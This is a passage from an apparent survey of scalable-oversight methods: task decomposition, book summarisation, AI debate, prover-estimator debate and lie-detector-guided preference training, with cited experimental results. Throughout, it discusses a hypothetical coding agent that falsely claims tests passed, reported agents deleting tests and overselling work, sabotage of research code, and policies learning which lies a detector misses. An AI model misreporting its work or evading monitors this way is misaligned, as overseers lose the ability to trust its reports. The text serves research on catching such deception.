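The scheme depends on people always being able to break a task they can't solve into easier ones. Hubinger notes that if some tasks need an insight that no tree of people can reproduce, the trained model won't be able to do them either. The people in the tree could also follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose, and the model would learn it.

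### Demonstrations and rewards

A developer can use the combined answer from the fourth step as a demonstration or as a reward. When it is a demonstration, the person and the copies read the coding agent's log and write the report the agent should have written, and the agent learns to write reports like it. Hubinger calls this imitative amplification. Amplified feedback uses the answer as a reward. The agent writes its own report, the person and the copies judge it, and the agent learns to write whatever they rate highly.

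The team can reward work that it recognises as good but could not produce itself, so rewards can push the agent beyond what the team could demonstrate. Rewards also bring back the incentive to deceive, because the agent benefits from any lie that the team misses. An agent trained to match a written report gains nothing by persuading anyone that a different report is true. However, copies of the model also answer the smaller questions. Hubinger warns that if the model chose these answers for their consequences, it might make them simpler and less useful so that the person relying on them became easier to predict.

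The two uses can be combined. One of Hubinger's proposals trains M to imitate Amp(M) and also to lower the probability of catastrophic behaviour, as assessed by Amp(M). In another, Amp(M) inspects M for deception every time the developer updates the model that M is learning to imitate, without supplying a training signal against it. These inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears, since a model that already deceives people may hide the evidence.

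### Where the coding agent's lie surfaces

The coding agent's message makes two claims, that it fixed the bug and that all the tests passed. An overseer could split the evaluation like this:

| Question | Where to look | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent change the code that caused the bug? | The changed files | Yes |
| Did it leave the tests as they were? | The changed files | Yes |
| Did it try to run the tests? | The command log | Yes |
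| Did the tests pass? | The output of that command | No, the test program did not start |
| Did the agent receive this output before it wrote the report? | The order of entries in the log | Yes |

Each question needs only a few lines of evidence, and a different model copy or person could answer each one. The fourth answer shows that the report is false, and the fifth shows that the agent had received the error message, so together they prove that the agent lied. If the agent had deleted failing tests, the answer to the second question would have revealed it.

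Questions drawn only from a report's own claims can miss what the report leaves out. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which a coding agent was asked to update a project's integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. The agent deleted one test that it had failed to convert, mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, and then told the user that the integration tests were converted. If a checker asked only whether the tests now in the file were in the new form, the answer could well be yes. Asking whether every test in the old file still exists would reveal the deletion.

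Such reports are uncommon but not negligible. Zhang had a language model apply a written rubric to real sessions. An agent oversold its work if it presented the work as more complete or better verified than it was, and the overselling was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. The model found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset and 0.1 per cent of 3,627 sessions from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study.

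### Summarising whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-3 family to summarise novels by decomposing the task. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged over 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then groups of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the whole book. When summarising later parts, it also received as many of the earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

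The experiment used both demonstrations and rewards. Human labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries to provide training data for a reward model. In a separate test on single passages, Wu and colleagues found that comparisons and demonstrations were about equally useful at first. After the model had trained on 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations, additional comparisons helped far more than additional demonstrations, and labellers produced comparisons three times as fast.

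During training, the labellers judged each summary against the text the model had received, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries, so they didn't have to read the books. Wu and colleagues estimated that having people read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per data point.

To test the finished models, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, write a summary and rate other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15 per cent received a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

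Whole-book summaries were rated lower than the summaries at any single step, since errors from every level end up in the final text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for "their hand". The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A labeller at the next level judges a summary only against the summaries below it, so they would have no reason to object if the proposal appeared again. Someone who has all the summaries can trace a single claim back to the original passage, but they would first have to suspect that the claim was wrong.

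Newer models can read an entire novel at once, so the original reason for splitting books has largely gone. That reason still applies to agents' records that run to millions of tokens. But Wu and colleagues measured the quality of summaries from a model with no evident reason to hide anything, so their results give little evidence about how well decomposition catches deliberate lies.

### One investigator for each suspicion

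An evaluation can also be split by the kind of fault being looked for. When a fault is deliberate, this has an advantage over splitting the material, because an investigator with one suspicion can follow it through several files. In the coding agent's case, one investigator might look for deleted tests, another for tests that check nothing, and a third for signs that the agent tested an outdated copy of the code.

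Redwood Research built a suitable test, Auditing Sabotage Bench, from nine machine-learning research codebases and sabotaged versions of them. It represents a situation in which a misaligned model that developers use for safety research quietly corrupts the work, for example to make AI systems appear safer than they are. Neither leading models nor people assisted by a model reliably caught the sabotage.

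*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) compared a lone model judge with two alternatives on this benchmark. Having models debate before the judge brought little or no benefit. Many agents working in parallel, each investigating a different, narrowly defined form of sabotage, beat the lone judge by about 0.09 AUROC, but chance could explain the difference.

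AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every sabotaged codebase above every honest one scores 1. A gain of 0.09 therefore means that the judge correctly orders about nine more in every hundred pairs of sabotaged and honest codebases.

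A small test can produce such a gain by chance. Suppose it contains nine honest codebases and one sabotaged version of each, which makes 81 pairs of an honest and a sabotaged codebase. If a single sabotaged version moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top, nine more pairs are in the right order and AUROC rises by 0.11. The result from Yudelson and colleagues, who describe their work as ongoing, is a reason to run a larger experiment but only weak evidence for decomposition. A developer would also need to know how much sabotage is caught at a tolerable rate of false alarms, which AUROC alone does not give.

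### Specialists who can only rule answers out

In the methods described so far, somebody can answer each smaller question and combine the answers. When a question crosses several specialities, there may be no expert who can combine them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses a weaker kind of judgment. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness is not a heart disease.

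Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options and a specialist for each one. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. If the answer is yes, they have the full solution, but if it is no, they know only that that option is wrong. Because they picked the specialist at random, each of the K − 1 wrong options is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

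This is enough to estimate a model's accuracy, A, without knowing the correct answers. When the model is right, its answer never matches the ruled-out option. The model is wrong with probability 1 − A, and its answer is then one of the K − 1 wrong options, so it matches the ruled-out option with probability 1/(K − 1). The frequency of matches, q, is therefore

q = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

and rearranging gives

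A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

With four options and matches on 10 per cent of questions, the estimate is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70 per cent.

The estimate needs more data than ordinary marking does. It takes (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n ruled-out options to match the precision of n full answers. With K = 4 and an accuracy A of 70 per cent, about 386 ruled-out options match 100 full answers. Yin and colleagues also show how to combine the two kinds of data, giving more weight to the more precise estimate.

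The calculation works only if the specialist is chosen at random. Suppose specialists instead choose which questions to comment on, and mostly rule out options so implausible that the model would never pick them. If this halves the frequency of matches to 5 per cent, the formula gives an accuracy of 85 per cent, although the true accuracy is still 70 per cent.

An accurate average also gives little information about any one answer. With four options, a ruled-out label identifies only a third of wrong answers, so it is a weak reward for individual outputs. It is better suited to comparing whole systems, which is how Yin and colleagues used it in training. They ran an automatic search over designs for an AI agent, scored each design by its estimated accuracy, and report that performance improved. To judge a single answer, it is better to ask the specialist responsible for the option the model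 chose, provided the specialists are as reliable as the method assumes. However, researchers can collect random labels before any model has answered and reuse them for many models.

### What can go wrong when the answers are combined

Some faults are visible only when the parts are read together. Suppose the coding agent renames a file of failing tests so that the test program no longer runs it. One checker sees the renaming as ordinary tidying. Another confirms from the log that every test that ran has passed. Both answers are correct, but the report is misleading. Wu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in fiction, where love or resentment may build up through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. In a mystery novel, the importance of an early detail may become clear only at the end.

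An evaluation can also be split badly. A missing question leaves part of the agent's conduct unexamined, however carefully the checkers answer the others. The danger increases if the model in training chooses the questions, because it can earn reward by choosing ones that don't expose its lies. A long argument can also be arranged so that its flaw is hard to locate in any single step. Researchers have studied this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, mainly in debate.

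False alarms accumulate as the number of questions grows. If each of n independent checks wrongly flags a sound answer with probability a, and one flag is enough to fail it, the share of sound answers that fail is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If 20 checks each have an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest answer, the chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent. The earlier calculation of when lying earns more reward than honesty valued an honest admission at 0.2 and set the reward for an undetected lie equal to the penalty for a detected one. Under those assumptions, an 18 per cent false-alarm rate raises the share of lies that must be caught from 40 to 51 per cent. If lies were as rare as severe overselling in Zhang's public sessions, about nine in ten flags would also be mistaken, even if the checks caught every lie.

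Requiring two flags before a report fails would cut the false-alarm rate from 18 per cent to under 2, but it would let through any lie that only one question can expose, such as the claim about tests that never started. The developer could instead make each check flag only clearer faults. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, each of the 20 checks could wrongly flag only about one sound answer in 2,000, and checkers that cautious would probably miss more lies. If the checkers are copies of one model, they may make the same mistakes. Their false alarms would then fall on fewer sound reports, but a lie that one copy overlooks is likely to escape the others too.

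An overseer can fix some of this by checking the whole as well as the parts. Running the project's original tests on a clean copy of the agent's finished code would reveal the failures that the renamed file concealed, even if nobody knew how the agent had hidden them. Comparing the whole project before and after the agent's work would show the deleted test in Zhang's example. An overseer can also read all the answers together and ask what the questions left out.

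A second review of only the flagged reports can remove many false alarms. Of 1,000 sound reports, the 20 checks would flag about 182. If a reviewer who sees the complete evidence wrongly upholds 5 per cent of these flags, about nine sound reports fail, which is less than 1 per cent of the total. The reviewer can also trace a doubtful answer back to the original log entry, as a reader with all the summaries could trace the marriage proposal to its source. The second review doesn't catch lies that no check flagged.

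These repairs work only if somebody can judge the whole once the smaller answers are available, and even this was difficult in the book experiment. Wu and colleagues thought that more reinforcement learning on the final summaries could in theory make them more coherent, but they found it hard in practice to train at the higher levels. Models trained on every level did no better than models trained only on a book's opening passages and the first summary that combined them.

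## Debate between models before a judge

Breaking a problem into smaller questions exposes a lie only if one of the questions is about it, and a model that chooses the questions can avoid asking that one. In debate, two models argue before a judge, and each model's opponent chooses what to ask it. Each model is rewarded for winning, so it learns to ask the questions that most damage the other's case.

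### The rules, and why lying might lose

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who provided the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers and may give the same one. A developer would train a model by having it debate copies of itself, and could later let the trained model answer without an opponent. Because human judging is expensive, a reward model could learn to predict the verdicts and decide most of the debates.

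The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues leave for experiments to confirm. A liar has to keep a whole false story consistent, and the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. The judge should therefore rule against a debater once the opponent shows that any of the debater's statements is false, whereas speakers in human debating contests lose marks for leaving arguments unanswered. Under the proposal, a debater also loses by switching to a new argument halfway through, which keeps the exchange short.

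Suppose the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, and that when an honest debater faces a liar, the judge sides with the honest one with probability p. The honest debater then receives 2p − 1 on average and the liar 1 − 2p, so honesty is rewarded more than lying whenever p is above one half. In the earlier calculation, an honest admission was worth less than an undetected lie because users prefer good news. A judge who rewards only truth removes that disadvantage. But p is an average, like the catch rate, and training will favour any kind of lie that the judge gets wrong more than half the time.

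In a debate over the coding agent's report, the agent first claims that it fixed the bug and that all the tests passed. Its opponent, a second copy of the model acting as reviewer, replies that the test program never started and quotes the error message. The agent might answer that a later run succeeded. The reviewer then asks for the line of the log where that run begins. If the agent names line 212, the judge finds only a command that lists files there. The judge has read two lines of the log and doesn't need to assess the code. If the agent had instead admitted that the tests never ran, and the reviewer had invented a successful run, the agent could have asked the reviewer for a line number in the same way.

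Debates about the code itself can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The dispute moves to one step of the function, then to the software library that step uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

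The judge in these debates decides only whether a claim is true, so an agent loses as much reward for an honest mistake as for a lie. To treat the two differently, the judge would also have to hear arguments about what the agent could have known when it wrote the report.

### What an ideal debate could settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, to work out which questions debate could help a judge answer. Their judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer questions in the class P. If a single model gives it an answer with evidence to check, it can answer questions in the class NP. If two models debate, and the number of moves can also grow polynomially, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the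 class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

A dispute over a count of prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle such a question. Suppose a debater overstates the number of primes below one billion. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge confirms that they add up to the disputed total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half to split next. After about 30 halvings, a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime, without ever counting the primes.

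The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater finds the best possible move, however much computation that takes, so the opponent always knows which half contains the error. It also assumes that the judge answers the last small question correctly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy for debates judged by people, who may answer incorrectly because of belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe.

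"AI safety via debate" tested the method with a small neural network in place of the human judge. The network had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random from the digit's strokes, the network was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns choosing the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of images, but on only 74.4 per cent when the dishonest debater did not have to name its false digit in advance. A coding agent should likewise have to commit to a precise report before anyone questions it.

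### Early experiments and hidden evidence

Researchers next tried debate on questions about short stories, mostly science fiction, at first with little success. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for a right or a wrong answer and supported it with short extracts. Online workers then had 90 seconds to consult the story and choose between the two answers. The extracts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. The sequel, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes. They chose correctly 74.8 per cent of the time with the extracts alone and 72.2 per cent with both rounds of argument, a difference that chance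 could explain.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear benefit from debate when the judge could not read the story. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could quote from it, and the software highlighted genuine quotations, so a dishonest debater could choose a misleading extract but not invent one. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for a randomly chosen answer, which is right half the time, while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, where a model also presents its answer unopposed. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy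 disappeared.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained this result with a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again using a hidden story and verified quotations. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Experiment | Who judged | Could judges open the story? | Accuracy without arguments | After consultancy | After debate |
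|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | For up to five minutes | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | No | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | No | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | No | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These results differ partly because some judges could not open the story themselves. They depended on the debaters for every fact about it, so the debate gave them evidence as well as arguments. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges could search the story, and the comparison group saw the same kind of extracts, so only the arguments could make a difference. Jain and colleagues found something similar in fact-checking, where selected quotations helped raters but two opposing cases did not.

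Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly. A coding agent's log falls somewhere between hidden and open text, because the overseer may be allowed to open it but lack the time to read it all. An opponent who quotes the right line therefore still adds evidence, although nobody can produce a verified quotation of what the agent knew.

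Comparing debate with consultancy also makes debate look better, because a judge in a consultancy hears only one side. Debate could win merely by presenting both. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separated this effect from that of rebuttal by including a "double consultancy", where the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate replies to the other. On hard questions, judges were right 56.7 per cent of the time with one consultant, 62.0 per cent with two and 65.7 per cent with a debate, so more than half of debate's lead over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. On easy questions, the accuracies were 73.5, 82.2 and 82.5 per cent, so almost all of the lead came from hearing both sides.

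A better reason to prefer debate for training is that, in Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. To make arguments more persuasive, they generated up to 16 versions of each and kept the one that a model predicted the judge would like best, a mild form of the pressure that training applies. Debate judges became more accurate because the advantage of defending the right answer grew. The errors that Michael and colleagues examined suggest why persuasiveness had opposite effects. In 46 per cent of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed a useful argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. A more skilled consultant, however, would be better at obscuring the relevant evidence, which consultants had done in 52 per cent of the consultancy errors.

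Lies that nobody argues against are no easier to recognise when they come from more recent models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued for true or false claims in conversations, and people who were unsure of the answer found both equally persuasive. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth.

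### People and models as judges

Overseers often start with a mistaken belief, such as that a confident report is accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can change such beliefs when no text is hidden from the judge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The five experiments had 507 human participants in total.

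In the main debate experiment, 92 people chose a statement, read one debate about it and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy experiment, the accuracy of 80 people fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. In an earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), accuracy rose less with debate, from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

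Participants started at 41.3 per cent accuracy, which is worse than guessing, so the items misled some of them. Carro and colleagues made each false statement plausible and consistent with a false general belief, such as that nobody has achieved controlled fusion. They also balanced the groups so that about half the participants held the false belief. Accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent in that half and from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent in the other. Most of the gain therefore came from people who held the false belief, and they still scored below chance. Some labels are also open to dispute. The dataset marks as false the statement that 3D printing has not yet produced artificial human organs, but that depends on what counts as an organ. No domain expert checked the statements.

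The low starting accuracy was partly due to chance in sampling. Participants in the other four experiments answered items from the same set and began at 50 to 52 per cent. Two of those groups also read a debate about their own question before discussing it with others. One rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent and the other from 50.5 to 54.3, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Pooling these two groups with the original 92 participants gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. Ten points is therefore probably a better estimate of the gain than the sixteen in the main result.

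The way people changed their minds is evidence that the improvement is real. Among the 92, about 35 per cent of those who began with the wrong statement switched to the right one, and about 11 per cent of those who began with the right one switched away from it. After consultancy, the rates were 41 and 44 per cent, so the consultant was about as likely to move people away from the right statement as towards it.

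Combining several verdicts helped further. Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it, and to 65.3 per cent when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Even the best of these methods gave the wrong verdict about a third of the time, so the reward would be noisy.

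Model judges showed no general gain. The table gives their accuracy when the researchers had not instructed them to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
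| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain from a debate. The researchers then told half the judges to adopt the false general belief and the other half the true one, which brought starting accuracy for the larger models close to 50 per cent. Debate then produced significant gains of seven points for GPT-4o and ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not for the others. The researchers had also told judges to revise the belief if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model weighed conflicting instructions. The paper's title is somewhat too sweeping, since a few model judges improved.

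Even mixed results are a problem for training, because models would have to judge most of the debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tests debate as a source of reward labels, found that it helps only where the debaters can classify answers better than the judge. In the sabotage experiment by Yudelson and colleagues, debate before a model judge brought little or no benefit.

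Nearly all of these experiments assigned one side to argue for a false answer. They measured whether a judge can recognise the truth in a debate, but not whether a model that can choose its answer would learn to tell the truth.

### When neither side can find the flaw

The debate about the tests ended at one line of the log, but some other false claims can't be narrowed down this way. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number x is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show both debaters that x is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. The liar divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor x to find out which, a problem so hard that common encryption systems rely on its difficulty. If the opponent picks a range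 without a factor, the liar can defend it truthfully and win.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The PSPACE theorem does not rule it out in practice, because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor the number. In this example, the opponent could also show the judge the quick test. The danger is greater where no accepted test exists, as when a coding agent claims that a program with thousands of functions contains no security hole. An experienced reviewer may be almost sure there is one but be unable to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments appeared in experiments reported in 2020, though no one had set out to produce them.

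One solution is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proved that an honest debater can then win with limited computing power. For a large program, the argument would have to explain how every part works and answer every plausible objection in advance. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies related proofs by a single model without an opponent.

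Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the debate short and change the opponent's task. In prover-estimator debate, the prover makes a claim and divides it into subclaims. The estimator only has to state how likely each subclaim, and each combination of them, is to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's figure for it is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns reward in proportion to the estimator's error, and if it is wrong, it loses reward. The debate continues inside the chosen subclaim until it reaches a question a person can answer.

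Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Under the old rules, an opponent who guessed would find it one time in ten, and the liar would win the other nine. Under the new rules, the estimator gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so the main claim fails. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once. In this simplified single round, its average gain is

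0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

A liar who cannot locate the flaw therefore gains nothing by hiding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward low while using only moderately more computing power than the prover. The computing power needed grows roughly eightfold with each added subclaim, so every claim has to split into just a few parts.

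An honest prover can win only under further assumptions. It must be able to answer every subquestion its argument raises, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims produce only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, so a doubt of 0.5 per cent about each study produces at most 2 per cent doubt about the claim. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100, so the same doubt about each step can produce up to 50 per cent doubt about the conclusion.

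An unstable argument loses even if it is sound, because the estimator cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety. In training, such false alarms would penalise honest agents whose work depends on many delicate steps. A coding agent could reduce the risk by supplying many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them matters little.

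An honest prover with a stable argument can still earn a very small reward. The theorem guarantees an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/256. The final human judgment alone can change the reward by up to 1, so errors in those judgments could easily outweigh the guaranteed amount. The definition of stability has also been hard to get right. It made an earlier version of the main theorem wrong, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the mistake.

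The guarantee also depends on training reaching the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do appreciably better by changing its strategy, and it defines the person's answer to the last small question as correct. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the 324 participants were still wrong about 41 per cent of the time after reading a debate. Their questions had not been reached by breaking a larger question down over many steps, and checking a line in a log should be much easier. A developer would have to measure how accurately people answer each kind of final question, since debaters would learn to steer towards the kinds that people get wrong.

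## Lie detectors that decide which answers get a careful review

Critics, split evaluations and debates all rely on someone judging carefully, but a training run produces far more answers than careful judges can read. A lie detector can help choose which answers they read. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested such a procedure, which they call SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors).

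### How SOLiD produces a reward

The detector works on a language model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. Cundy and Gleave took the activations from the model's middle layer at the last token of an answer and fitted a logistic regression to them. This multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total z into an estimated probability that the answer is deceptive:

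p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The detector flags an answer if p exceeds a threshold that the developer chooses. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Expensive, reliable evaluators mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer fits the detector to these labels.
2. The detector scores all the other answers in the dataset.
3. Flagged answers go to the reliable evaluators. The rest go to cheap evaluators, who may believe a plausible lie.
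4. The evaluators' scores determine which of two answers to the same prompt the dataset records as preferred.
5. The developer trains the policy on these preferences.

If the activations behind the coding agent's false report resemble those of known lies, the detector sends the report to a reviewer, who opens the log, finds the error message and rejects the report. The detector amplifies the overseer by directing experts' limited time to the reports most likely to be lies, though it supplies no evidence about the tests themselves. In principle, it can also distinguish lies from honest errors better than a fact-checking tool can, because the activations may show that the model had access to the truth.

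Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of evaluator with fixed scores. A lie that escaped the detector scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a flagged lie −1. They turned these scores into preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, so an undetected lie beat the truth 73 per cent of the time and a flagged lie 12 per cent of the time. (Their paper gives the second figure as 5 per cent, but 12 follows from the scores.) If the detector catches a share d of the lies, the share of pairs whose label favours the lie is

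0.73(1 − d) + 0.12d.

With a catch rate of 80 per cent, about 24 per cent of the labels still favour lying.

### When the policies became honest

The experiment used DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 conversations written by language models. Each conversation contains background facts given to an assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's records show that a fault made it recommend unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has. Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as deceptive if the earlier conversation directly contradicted it. Such an answer therefore can't result from missing information, though it could result from misreading.

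They mostly trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Before this training, it gave deceptive answers 22 per cent of the time, typically when the background facts said outsiders were forcing it to lie or when the lie was very innocuous. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers and agreed with human labels in 91 per cent of cases checked.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the recorded pairs, making it more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the rejected one. The policy writes no new answers during this training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that requires a reward model trained on the preferences. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, eight in this experiment, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes the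 policy more likely to write the answers that scored above the group's average.

With GRPO, policies lied in more than 85 per cent of answers when the detector had caught 60 to 70 per cent of lies. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from FAR.AI, the research organisation where Cundy and Gleave work, reports that the lying rate dropped substantially, from 45 per cent to as low as 7, only when the detector caught more than 75 per cent of lies. The paper itself gives a lying rate above 85 per cent just below that point. The rate evidently changes abruptly, but exactly where is uncertain. DPO policies lied about half as often on average and never in more than 65 per cent of answers. At the catch rates that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic, DPO policies lied in less than 25 per cent of answers.

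The table describes three of the trained policies, each tested on the same 100 prompts.

| Training method | Detector's catch rate during labelling | Deceptive answers after training | Detector scores of the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Mostly below the threshold, but many well above those of truthful answers |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Close to those of truthful answers |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | Clearly higher than those of truthful answers |

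Under the scores above, lying earns less reward on average than honesty once the detector catches more than a third of lies. If the detector had caught lies at random, the policy in the first row should therefore have become honest. It lied anyway because training had taught it which lies the detector would miss.

### Exploration and regularisation

GRPO finds such lies because it lets the policy try many answers to the same question. Suppose five of eight answers are honest and score 1, two are lies that the detector catches and score −1, and one is a lie that it misses and scores 2. The group's average is 0.625. The honest answers are 0.375 above it and the undetected lie is 1.375 above it, so training reinforces that lie much more strongly than any one honest answer. In DPO, the policy sees only one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question, so it is hard for it to learn what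 distinguishes the lies the detector misses. It mainly learns how often the labels favour lying, and its deception rate rises gradually as the catch rate falls.

A high catch rate also leaves the reward model with fewer examples of successful lies. The researchers used 58,500 pairs for preference training. A detector that catches 57 per cent of lies misses about 25,000 of them, and one that catches 95 per cent misses about 2,900. The smaller number of examples probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In experiments with a more capable type of reward model, the reward model's success at recognising undetected lies fell from about 55 per cent to about 35 per cent as the catch rate rose from 70 to 88 per cent, while the policy's deception rate fell from about 90 per cent to about 25 per cent. Reinforcement learning may magnify the difference, since it can heavily favour one kind of answer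 even when its reward is only slightly higher. The more capable reward model generally led to more deception at a given catch rate, presumably because it needed fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

The policy's freedom to change matters as well. Developers usually limit it with KL regularisation, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which in this case was the model after it had learned to imitate the preferred answers. GRPO then maximises

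J = R − βD,

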